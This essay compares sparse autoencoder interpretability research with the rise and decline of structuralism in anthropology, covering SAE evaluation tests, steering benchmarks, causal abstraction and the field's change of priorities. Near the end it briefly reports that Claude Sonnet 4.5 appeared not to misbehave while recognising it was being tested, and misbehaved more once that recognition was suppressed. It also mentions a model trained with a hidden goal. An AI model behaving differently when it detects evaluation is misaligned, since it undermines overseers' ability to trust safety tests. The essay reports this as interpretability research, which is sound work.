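In 2024 Wes Gurnee devised a test that replaces a model's activations with an SAE's copies and measures how much the predictions change. For comparison, he also moved each activation in a random direction, as far from the original as the SAE's copy was. The SAE's copies changed the predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much. Claflin repeated the test and got a factor of about three. SAEs therefore tend to lose information that the model uses.

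A larger dictionary recovers some of this. But in another 2024 study, Joshua Engels and two colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same text as smaller ones. A linear rule could predict about half of the error from the activation, and the rest stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew. This is evidence against the idea that a big enough SAE would capture everything, but it doesn't show whether the fault lies in the SAE or in the theory of features behind it.

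### Artificial data with known features

Researchers can separate the two by making artificial activations for which the theory is true. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test that built each activation from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The researchers gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the correct numbers, which nobody knows for a real model.

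When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs found almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variation. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a close match in the BatchTopK SAE, with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as seems true of language. The most common appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three per million. All four designs explained 71% of the variation, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

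It isn't surprising that an SAE misses a feature with few training examples. The result with equally common features is more damaging, because the three designs had plenty of examples and TopK's success proves that the features could be found. The reconstruction scores alone would not have shown the failure.

These results are evidence against particular SAE designs and against reconstruction as a measure of success, but they can't be evidence against the superposition hypothesis, because the researchers built the data to satisfy it. The features also occurred independently of one another, which is unlikely in a real model.

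### Partly random dictionaries

The same researchers then turned to real models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. Heap and colleagues had trained ordinary SAEs on random models; here the model was trained and part of the SAE was random. There were three versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
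- **Frozen encoder.** The patterns that activate the latents are random and never change.

In every version, training could adjust the rest of the SAE. The headline comparison used four common tests:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
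| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, researchers might try to change a model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. If this works as well with a partly random SAE as with a trained one, success is poor evidence that the trained SAE found the model's features.

But "partly random" covers a wide range, and the soft-frozen SAE, which came closest overall, could still learn a good deal. A direction of length 1 can keep 0.8 of its random starting direction and have a learned part of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A learned part of 0.6 is large in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

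SAEs with fully frozen parts did clearly worse on some tests. With JumpReLU, the SAE explained 0.58 of the variation when its decoder was frozen and 0.60 when its encoder was frozen, compared with 0.85 when both were trained. On the editing test, the frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62. Training the directions therefore has an effect that these two tests can detect.

The test of detecting concepts was much less sensitive. In one comparison, the SAE with the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. This test uses only the latents' activations, which the encoder determines, so random decoder directions do little to lower the score. Even the SAE with the frozen encoder scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

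The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They also propose that a new design should clearly beat the frozen versions, a kind of standard that Lévi-Strauss's readers never had for judging his analyses.

### Probes against simple baselines

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect something in a model's activations, such as whether a text is positive. Its input can be the activations themselves or an SAE's latents. If the latents correspond to the model's concepts, a probe trained on them should do better than one trained on the activations when good examples are scarce, because there are fewer irrelevant patterns it could fit.

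Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues made this prediction in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and tested it on more than a hundred datasets. They made the task difficult in four ways: few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and a change in the kind of text between training and testing. Probes on latents performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results.

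Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025 for detecting harmful requests. Probes on raw activations did better than probes on latents, especially on kinds of text missing from the training examples. The team changed its research priorities in response.

These results are strong evidence against a practical version of the weak claim, that latents make better detectors, but weaker evidence against the strong claim. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain information that the activation lacks, and an ordinary probe may find the right direction without the SAE. So the model's true units could exist and still give a probe no advantage.

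### Repairing the tool or the theory

After a failed test, scientists can often keep a theory by changing something else. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. They tried the same repair for Mercury, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, didn't exist. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that a repair is legitimate if it makes new predictions and some of them succeed. By this standard, Lévi-Strauss's explanation of the Nass version is a poor repair, because it fits that version but doesn't predict what the next one should look like.

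Most fixes in dictionary learning have changed the SAE. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, were introduced to address feature absorption. The fix fails if a general latent for animals does not also respond to dogs. Matryoshka SAEs did no better than BatchTopK at finding known features in the artificial data, so a fix for one problem may do little for another.

Some researchers have also changed their claims. Leask and colleagues gave up on finding a single correct dictionary, and Bhalla and colleagues look for curves instead of separate directions. Claflin makes a larger change, proposing that models store combinations of features in addition to the features themselves. Training an SAE together with a component for such combinations reduced the reconstruction error by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162, and roughly halved the damage to the model's predictions. As in Claflin's earlier test, though, most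 of the improvement came from weighted sums of latents, which the older theory already allows.

Blaming the SAE rather than the theory is reasonable as long as SAEs also fail on data for which the theory is true. If a design could reliably find the features in realistic artificial data but still left a large, important error on real models, the theory would be more likely to be wrong. None of the four designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is good enough for that test yet, since even TopK missed 57% of the features when some were rare.

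## Whether the mind or the model uses the units

An analysis can fit every way people use a set of words without describing how they think. Goodenough's *Componential Analysis* defines *uncle* by five conditions. An uncle is male, is two steps away in the family tree, is neither an ancestor nor a descendant, and belongs to an older generation, and any marriage that links him to the speaker is in that older generation. If one condition changes, English speakers use another term, such as *aunt* for a woman or *nephew* for a man from a younger generation.

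This shows that the conditions affect which word people choose, but not that anyone checks them in their head. A speaker who thought of an uncle as "a parent's brother or an aunt's husband" would use the word for the same men as someone who did check the conditions. Anthropologists said that an analysis had psychological reality if people thought with its units. Burling's count showed that many analyses can fit the same words, so anthropologists needed evidence beyond that fit.

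### Two analyses of American kin terms

The best-known test compared two analyses of American English. Anthony Wallace and John Atkins published one in 1960. They sorted relatives by sex, by generation, and by how far they were from the direct line of descent. In simplified form, and with only the terms used for men, it looks like this:

| | Two generations up | One up | Same | One down | Two down |
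|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineal | grandfather | father | (self) | son | grandson |
| Colineal | | uncle | brother | nephew | |
| Ablineal | | | cousin | | |

Wallace and Atkins knew that other analyses were possible and wanted the one "most proximate to psychological reality", but, as Boster notes, they offered no method for finding it. Goodenough analysed the same vocabulary in 1965, using himself as the informant, and rejected analyses that "just didn't sit right".

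A. Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade published the rival analysis in 1964. They counted how many generations apart two relatives were, whichever was older, and used two degrees of distance from the direct line instead of three:

| | Two generations apart | One apart | Same generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | grandfather, grandson | father, son | brother |
| Collateral | | uncle, nephew | cousin |

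The terms that share a cell are reciprocals. If one man is another's grandfather, the other is his grandson. A further feature, seniority, distinguishes the terms.

Romney and D'Andrade then tested both analyses on 116 high-school students. They presented all 56 possible sets of three from eight male kin terms and asked which term in each set was most different from the other two. For *grandfather*, *father* and *grandson*, Wallace and Atkins's table suggests *grandson*, which is three generations below *father* and four below *grandfather*. Romney and D'Andrade's table suggests *father*, because *grandfather* and *grandson* share a cell.

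Most students chose *father*, and they generally judged reciprocals to be more alike than terms from neighbouring generations. Romney and D'Andrade also used the answers to place the terms in a space, with similar terms close together. Its three dimensions matched features of their own analysis: reciprocity, number of generations apart, and distance from the direct line.

However, the list of features alone was not enough to make the prediction. *Grandfather* differs from *grandson* only in seniority and from *father* only in the number of generations, so counting differences gives a tie. Romney and D'Andrade's analysis predicts *father* only if seniority counts for less than the number of generations.

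The result also depends on the wording. Boster reports that when the terms are *my grandfather*, *my father* and *my grandson*, most people pick *my grandson*, as Wallace and Atkins's analysis predicts. Boster's explanation is that *my* makes people think of particular individuals instead of relationships. Two older men have more in common with each other than with a boy, although being a grandfather is closely tied to being a grandson.

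Boster still prefers Romney and D'Andrade's analysis because kin terms name relationships, not types of person. A man is an uncle only to certain nieces and nephews. This is a good argument about what the words mean, but the two versions of the test suggest that the same person can think with either set of features, depending on the question. A student who groups *grandfather* with *grandson* when asked to compare them may not use that grouping when deciding what to call someone.

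Wierzbicka (1987), in *Kinship semantics*, proposed finding the psychologically real meanings of kin terms by defining them only through concepts that every language has a word for. This would keep the analyst's English out of the definitions and rule out many alternative definitions. It would not show that speakers think in those concepts, so a test on speakers would still be necessary.

Few anthropologists went on to run such tests. According to Boster, they took up Romney and D'Andrade's method but used it for a different purpose. They built the analysis directly from people's judgements of similarity, instead of building it from the vocabulary and then checking it against those judgements. Widmer, Romney and Boyd (1999), in *Cognitive Aspects of Step-Terms in American Kinship*, did this with college students and found that the division between blood relatives and step-relatives was crucial.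 An analysis made this way will agree with the judgements it came from. Boster regrets that anthropologists lost the idea of checking a model against independently collected data.

### Changing the units inside a model

Romney and D'Andrade could change the question they asked students, but not the students' thoughts. AI researchers can change a model's activations while it works, so they can distinguish units that only carry information from units the model uses, which they couldn't do by observation alone.

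Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example based on a test for children and animals. The test shows two pairs of pictures and asks whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or both don't. Suppose two networks always answer correctly:

- Network A works out whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, then compares the two results.
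- Network B also works out whether the first pair matches, but does nothing with the result. It computes the answer separately from all four pictures.

In both networks, a latent could perfectly track whether the first pair matches. If researchers reverse the latent's value, network A changes its answer and network B doesn't. Choosing among the three contrasts in the four sibling terms posed the same kind of problem, but researchers who can change a network's internal values can find out which contrasts it uses.

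Researchers mainly use three kinds of intervention. In *ablation*, they remove a unit by setting it to zero or to its average value. In the earlier example, the SAE encoded the activation (1.9, 0.3) using a latent with value 1.7 and direction (1, 0), leaving an error of (0.2, 0.3). To ablate that latent, researchers set it to zero and add the error back, so the next layer receives (0.2, 0.3). If the model's predictions get worse, the model was probably using something in that direction. If they don't, the model may have ignored it, or another latent may carry the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues used ablation to find that stable latents matter most to GPT-2's predictions.

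*Steering* means raising or lowering a unit's activation to produce a behaviour, as was done with Golden Gate Claude. If researchers hold the same latent at 5, the next layer receives (5.2, 0.3).

An *interchange intervention* copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model correctly completes "2 * (3 + 5) =" with 16 and "3 * (2 + 1) =" with 9, and researchers think one part of its activation stores the sum in brackets. They run the first problem again, but replace that part with its value from the second. The answer depends on what the part stores:

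| What the part stores | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| the sum in brackets | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| the number outside the brackets | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| the final answer | 9 |
| nothing the model uses here | 16 |

An answer of 6 is good evidence because neither of the original problems has that answer. The linguists did a similar test when they swapped *p* for *b* in *pat*, but they changed a sound in a word rather than a state in a speaker's brain.

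Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test on transcoder latents in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Their analysis suggested that it first identified the state as Texas. When they suppressed a group of latents related to Texas and activated a group related to California, it answered Sacramento.

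This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital, but weaker evidence that the latents are the model's own units. The researchers changed whole groups of latents, and a different dictionary covering the same directions could have produced the same swap. They also reported that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

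### How well latents steer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how often latents do what their labels suggest, which striking examples don't show. It tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

For each concept, they steered the model while giving it ten everyday instructions. They tried 14 steering strengths, used half the instructions to choose the best one, and scored the method on the other half. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which a low rating on any one of them pulls down sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single zero makes the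 score zero.

In a separate test, the methods had to detect which texts contained a concept. These are averages over the four settings:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
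| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words in the text | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting tells the model to include the concept. Its success isn't evidence against latents as units, because developers train these models to follow instructions, and a model might use its own features to do so. The difference in means is a more relevant comparison. Researchers compute it by averaging the activations for texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it. This direction steered better than the latent, and ReFT-r1, which also adds a single direction, did much better still. The limits of steering with one direction therefore don't fully explain the latents' low scores.

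The detection scores show why correlation is weak evidence of use. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. Word counts, which don't use the model's activations, detected concepts almost as well.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were partly to blame. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically labelled latents, and often described single words instead of broader ideas. If a latent has the wrong label, a failure to steer towards that label doesn't show whether the latent is a real unit.

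Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that choosing latents more carefully closed most of the gap. A latent's influence on the model's output best predicted how well it would steer. The texts that activated it, which automatic labels describe, predicted little about its steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with the topic tags, such as *baseball*, that people give their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts, removed latents with little influence on the output, and selected the 50 best remaining matches.

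They then steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents on AxBench's test, choosing a separate strength for each. For several forums, the scores came close to LoRA's but stayed below prompting's. In a typical success, the model was steered with a latent matched to *alcohol* and asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about drinking too much, which earned 1.5.

Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so the tags may have been easier concepts. But easier concepts alone don't explain why steering with latents nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept. Removing the filter for influence on the output made only a modest difference. Latents that Jørgensen and Hansen had matched to a topic by their activations therefore tended to steer towards it, in contrast to what Arad and colleagues had found.

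This result does respond to AxBench, but only for a small selection of latents. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents, and the method searched them for the best matches, whereas AxBench sampled concepts from the whole list. The result shows that some latents both detect a topic and push the model towards it, but not how many do. The same method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

The judge also made mistakes. When a latent for Spain led the model to write a code comment in Spanish, the judge gave the response a zero on whether it included the concept. Errors like this could make steering look worse than it is.

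### Steering without a unit

Even perfect steering would not prove that a latent is one of the model's units. Suppose the next layer uses only the first number of a two-number activation. The direction (1, 0) exactly matches what the layer uses. Pushing along (0.8, 0.6) has 80% of the effect, and pushing 25% harder makes up the difference. Almost any direction that isn't at right angles to the one the model uses will work to some extent.

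Experiments with real SAEs show something similar. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most similar to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well. If a group of similar latents all have the same effect, researchers can't use that effect to tell which of them, if any, the model uses.

How easily a latent steers the model can also depend on the other latents in the dictionary. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) could partly predict the strength a latent needed from how close its neighbours were, before running the model. The rank correlation was up to 0.55 in absolute value. In Qwen3-8B, one of the two models tested, the closeness of the neighbours predicted whether a latent would steer but not how much strength it needed. In the deeper layers of both models, steering often required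 more strength than the experiments allowed.

Strong steering can also put the model in a state that no text would produce. Wu and colleagues found that, with every method they tested, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen called steering "*controlled* damage". A damaged model's behaviour is a poor guide to how the undamaged model works. Similarly, pressing on someone's eye makes them see light without showing how they normally see.

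Interchange interventions reduce this risk, since every value they insert comes from a real run. But the inserted values and the existing ones can still form a combination that never occurs in a real run. Suppose the first number of an activation is 1 for texts about France and 0 for other texts, and later layers ignore it. The second number is always 0, but if it rose, later layers would switch the output to French.

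A researcher tests the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) by copying its value from a text about France, (1, 0), into a text about something else, (0, 0), which gives (0.5, 0.5). The increase in the second number makes the model switch to French, so the diagonal direction appears to represent the concept of France. But the second number is 0 for the original text about France, so the model never used this mechanism without the intervention.

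Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and called it an interpretability illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the structure such tests find is real. In the example, the route does exist in the network's weights. But the strong claim about latents is about how the model computes on ordinary inputs, and a route the model never takes on those inputs doesn't support that claim.

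### Any algorithm in any network

Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for directions that fit it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a general theory of when a simple algorithm describes a network. Roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. The theory is partly intended to prevent "just-so" stories that have no connection to how the network works.

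In a trained network that performed the picture-pair task, researchers couldn't find separate groups of neurons for "first pair matches" and "second pair matches". They did find suitable parts after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same activations with a new set of directions. The method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by trying many interchange interventions and adjusting the directions until the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions.

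As with kin terms, a test of the analysis has become a way of building it. The more freely researchers can adjust the map between the network and the algorithm, the less a good result means. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can take any form, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always lead to different activations and that the network is large enough for the algorithm.

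If each input produces a different activation, a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table that assigns each activation the value the algorithm would have at that point. For each swap, the map can also supply an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The network may never have computed the value, because the map can supply it.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. Their texts mention two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with one giving something to the other. After "Kristi gave it to", the right answer is *Juana*. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was mentioned first or second.

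Interchange interventions that used flexible maps made Pythia language models give the algorithm's answer 100% of the time, even when the models had random parameters and could not do the task. Because the method finds the same algorithm in trained and untrained models, we can't use it to learn what training produced.

In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model began to learn the task at about 3,000 steps. A linear map, which can only rotate the space, came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues couldn't formally justify this preference. The linear map was also sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that it too had learned part of the task.

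The theorem doesn't apply directly to SAEs. An SAE learns its directions without a target algorithm, and its decoder can only add them up. But a researcher who searches through thousands of latents and strengths for an effect regains some of the freedom these limits remove, so a successful search needs a separate check.

### Tests on new cases

One such check is to compare the trained model with random models, as Heap and colleagues did for automatic labels. But a trained model can pass this check even if its map fits only the examples used to build it.

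The best reply to the theorem is to require success on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on different names, it failed. It had passed earlier tests on unseen sentences with familiar names, so testing on a random held-out part of the data was not enough to reveal the problem. Berko's *wug* test was convincing for the same reason, because children had to apply word endings to made-up words they had never heard.

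Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their account. They accept that network B carries out network A's algorithm in a minimal sense, because a complicated set of interventions makes it behave as if it did. One of these interventions replaces B's calculation of the answer with a calculation about the second pair alone. But they argue that a description explains little unless it helps predict what the system will do next. If a child solves the picture task by comparing matches, the child should also succeed when the second pair consists of arrows, provided they can tell up from down.

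Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models. They used linear maps to locate variables in a model, then used those variables to predict whether the model would handle altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might then be given the price in Turkish lira. The variables helped predict success where other methods could fail. This is evidence that the variables are part of how the models work, although it doesn't show that an SAE would have found them.

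A model's mistakes can also help test whether it uses a unit. Geiger and colleagues discuss three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part carries the information, the system uses that information, and the part can be wrong. Suppose a model answers 18 to "2 * (3 + 5) =". If a set of latents stores the sum in brackets and the model made its mistake there, they should read 9 instead of 8, and correcting them should change the answer to 16. AxBench doesn't test for this, because it measures whether steering can put a concept into the model's answer, not whether the latent explains the answers the model gives without steering.

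## Why structuralism declined and sparse autoencoders lost favour

By 1976 anthropologists had good evidence against parts of Lévi-Strauss's work, but structuralism was already losing supporters before most of that evidence arrived. By early 2025 AI researchers had good evidence against some of the hopes for SAEs, which lost supporters soon after that evidence appeared.

### A conference in Baltimore

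In October 1966, more than a hundred scholars from nine countries met at Johns Hopkins University. The published proceedings, *The Structuralist Controversy* (Macksey and Donato, 1970), describe the meeting as the first time anyone in the United States had considered structuralism across disciplines. Barthes and Lacan gave papers, but the one that became famous was a criticism of structuralism by the French philosopher Jacques Derrida.

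Derrida argued that people had nearly always thought of a structure as having a centre that holds it together and limits how its parts can change places. God, man and consciousness had all played this role. The other parts can replace one another, but the centre can't. The centre is therefore part of the structure, because it organizes the other parts, but also outside it, because the rules of exchange don't apply to it. Derrida concluded that people supply the centre themselves because they want something fixed, and that without it each sign leads only to other signs.

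Derrida's main example was Lévi-Strauss, who began *The Elementary Structures of Kinship* by opposing nature to culture. Lévi-Strauss assigned whatever is universal and spontaneous to nature, and whatever depends on a society's rules to culture. But the ban on incest is both universal and a rule. Lévi-Strauss called this a scandal, and Derrida replied that it was scandalous only to people who had accepted the opposition.

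Lévi-Strauss kept using the opposition as a tool, aiming, in Derrida's words, "to preserve as an instrument that whose truth-value he criticizes". He also admitted that he could have started *The Raw and the Cooked* from a different myth, that analysis would never reach a hidden unity, and that his book was itself a kind of myth. Derrida asked whether all accounts of a myth were then equally good, and thought Lévi-Strauss had no answer.

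In the discussion afterwards, the philosopher Jean Hyppolite asked where the centre of an algebraic structure would be. It was a good question, because a table of rules can define such a structure completely. A centre is also hard to find in a table of English consonants. Derrida's argument works better against theories that offer a final meaning, as Lévi-Strauss's theory of myth sometimes seemed to, than against structural analysis in general.

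Derrida's argument also didn't draw on fieldwork. He acknowledged that Lévi-Strauss offered his analyses as hypotheses that new information could overturn, but he didn't try to overturn any. Shankman's survey of cannibal cooking came out three years later, and the main criticisms of the Asdiwal study came out eight to ten years later. Burling had already published his count of possible analyses, but Derrida didn't use it.

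### History, practice and politics

In a new preface dated November 1971, Macksey and Donato doubted that structuralism still meant anything as a concept. They wrote that all the leading figures except Lévi-Strauss had made a point of distancing themselves from the word. They also thought Derrida's reading of Saussure had reduced the influence of linguistics more than technical objections to the linguists' models had. This is good evidence about the literary side of the movement, since both editors had helped bring structuralism to America.

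Other critics wanted more attention to history. Derrida had pointed out that Lévi-Strauss could describe a structure only by setting aside how it came about. Clarke reports that later structuralists similarly complained that an unchanging unconscious can't explain why societies change. Lacan and Althusser revised the theory to allow for change, but Clarke considered their versions essentially the same theory.

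Anthropologists were also turning to practice, or what people actually do. At Baltimore, Neville Dyson-Hudson said that both Lévi-Strauss and Radcliffe-Brown had ignored individuals, and he recommended supplementing the study of structure with work on how social forms arise from people's dealings with one another. Pierre Bourdieu later built a theory of practice, drawing on fieldwork in Algeria, where he found that families used marriage rules strategically instead of simply obeying them. Clifford Geertz and others turned to interpretation, asking what an event meant to the people involved. Evidence therefore played a larger part in the decline of structuralism among anthropologists than among literary critics.

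Intellectual fashion contributed to both the rise and the fall of structuralism. Clarke was struck by how easily and quickly French intellectuals had moved to it from phenomenology, the philosophy of conscious experience. Many who were absorbed in subjective experience at the start of the 1960s were announcing "the death of the subject" by the start of the 1970s. By 1975 Kurzweil believed structuralism was dead but deserved "a proper burial", because few critics had examined it as a whole and the public knew it mainly in watered-down versions.

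The anthropologist Graeber (2017), in *At long last*, blamed structuralism's decline on the French university system, in which one professor usually dominated each discipline. Lévi-Strauss therefore faced little challenge in the second half of his career, and his followers first treated him as an oracle and then renounced him. Structuralism also lost support for political reasons. After the protests of May 1968, radical thinkers in Paris distrusted Hegel's idea that a higher unity overcomes opposites, because states and communist parties had used it to justify their authority. They came to see binary oppositions as part of the same problem.

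### Was structuralism refuted?

Graeber thinks scholars abandoned structuralism without solving its problems. One of these problems was where a cultural code exists if the people who follow it can't state it. It might be in their minds, in their language, or in the layout of the buildings they move through.

Graeber was introducing a book by his teacher Terence Turner, who had developed a different form of structuralism. Turner treated each episode of a myth as an action that changes the characters' relationships. He also knew from long fieldwork with the Kayapó of Brazil which parts of a story listeners found funny or frightening. But he withdrew the book after it had reached proofs, and it didn't appear until 2017, so few people could test the approach. When Turner explained some of his interpretations to Kayapó friends, they weren't interested, though they didn't disagree.

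Doja distinguishes Lévi-Strauss's anthropology from structuralism, the intellectual fashion that grew up around it, and argues that critics of the fashion overlooked his main aim. Doja concedes that only a few anthropologists have used Lévi-Strauss's methods.

Kurzweil pointed out that nobody could demonstrate the unconscious structures empirically. This also made the general theory hard to disprove, so the lack of a refutation is a weak defence. The parts that people could check had mixed results. Several claims about the Tsimshian failed, while other structuralist work survived under different names.

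Phonologists still use distinctive features, although they disagree about whether people are born with them. Literary scholars developed narratology, the study of how stories work. Tzvetan Todorov, who also spoke at Baltimore, named it in 1969. One of its basic distinctions is between the order of events and the order in which a story tells them. Oedipus has killed Laius before Sophocles' play begins, but he describes the killing only partway through. Readers can agree on both orders without accepting any theory of the mind.

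Mathematical work on kinship also continued. Macksey and Donato thought that mathematics had served Lévi-Strauss's study of kinship better than linguistics had, and cited a model that Philippe Courrège published in 1965. The marriage rules of the Kariera of Western Australia show why mathematics was useful. Each person belonged to one of four sections:

| Man's section | Wife's section | Children's section |
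|---|---|---|
| Banaka | Burung | Palyeri |
| Burung | Banaka | Karimera |
| Karimera | Palyeri | Burung |
| Palyeri | Karimera | Banaka |

The last row shows that a Banaka man's mother is Karimera, so her brother is too. The third row shows that her brother's daughter is Burung, which is the section a Banaka man marries into. The same holds for men of the other three sections, so the rules always allow a man to marry his mother's brother's daughter. Anyone can check the table against records of actual marriages.

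### The rush to SAEs and the retreat

In April 2024 the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet the following month, and Golden Gate Claude made the method famous.

In 2026, the linguist Christopher Potts, one of the creators of the AxBench steering test, recalled that for about ten months from May 2024 people used "mech-interp" to mean only SAEs, and that junior researchers often couldn't imagine another approach. In August 2024, Potts had publicly called this convergence on SAEs premature, because they had no record of success that justified neglecting the alternatives.

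Potts thought the retreat from SAEs was as abrupt as their adoption and no more rational. In his view, most negative results had little effect until influential insiders began to criticize SAEs, and then people overreacted, as if finding that one tool had limited uses meant the whole field was useless. This is one participant's view, and Potts works on causal methods that compete with SAEs. DeepMind's April goals show that at least one large team had committed to SAEs before Golden Gate Claude.

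Researchers in the field had been discussing the problems for some time. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a joint survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organizations, included a section on the flaws of SAEs. In March, the DeepMind team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) announced that it was giving basic SAE research a lower priority. The team explained that its own disappointing results with probes would not have been enough to change its plans. But other groups had also found that SAEs did poorly at probing, at steering, and at making models forget selected knowledge. The few clear successes were mostly in niche or contrived settings.

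They reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but said they would keep SAEs as a tool and that others should continue working on them. They also found it very hard to tell which flaws were fundamental and which were fixable.

This supports only part of Potts's account. The field did adopt SAEs before it had good evidence that they were useful, but it retreated from them after several independent tests. Potts may still be right that most people took notice of the results only after well-known sources reported them.

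Opinion on interpretability remained divided in 2025. In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more interpretability research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published by AI Frontiers in May, argued that the whole field depended on a flawed assumption. In July, Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he had given up hope of completely reverse-engineering models but still thought interpretability was useful.

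In December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper recommended starting with a practical problem, trying the simplest method first, and measuring progress on a task that could prove the researchers wrong. Its main example was a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to misbehave 0% of the time, but it had often recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not do better.

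The team also criticized itself for spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction without knowing how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would make possible. The researchers felt that in the first six months they had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought the change went too far, objecting that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would be useful. Another, a long-standing sceptic, blamed the earlier enthusiasm on the community's "genius worship culture". Graeber had said much the same about Lévi-Strauss's followers. Such explanations are easy to give afterwards and don't show whether the admired person was wrong.

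Work on SAEs continued through 2026. After the DeepMind team changed its priorities, Bhalla and colleagues published a study of curves, Nelson and colleagues published more stable designs, and Jørgensen and Hansen published a reply to AxBench.

### Tools for finding the unexpected

According to Nanda, people originally hoped that SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each one cleanly, and break a model's activations down completely. By 2025 only the first hope still looked promising to him, and he noted that it was a weaker claim.

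Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can help researchers find concepts they didn't know to look for. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so researchers must already know what they are looking for, whereas an SAE needs no labels. It produces a list of latents that people can search, and one of them may suggest a new idea. Google DeepMind credits SAEs with helping to reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that they sometimes plan ahead. In another study, a model had been trained to pursue a hidden goal, and researchers who didn't know the goal used SAEs to help find it.

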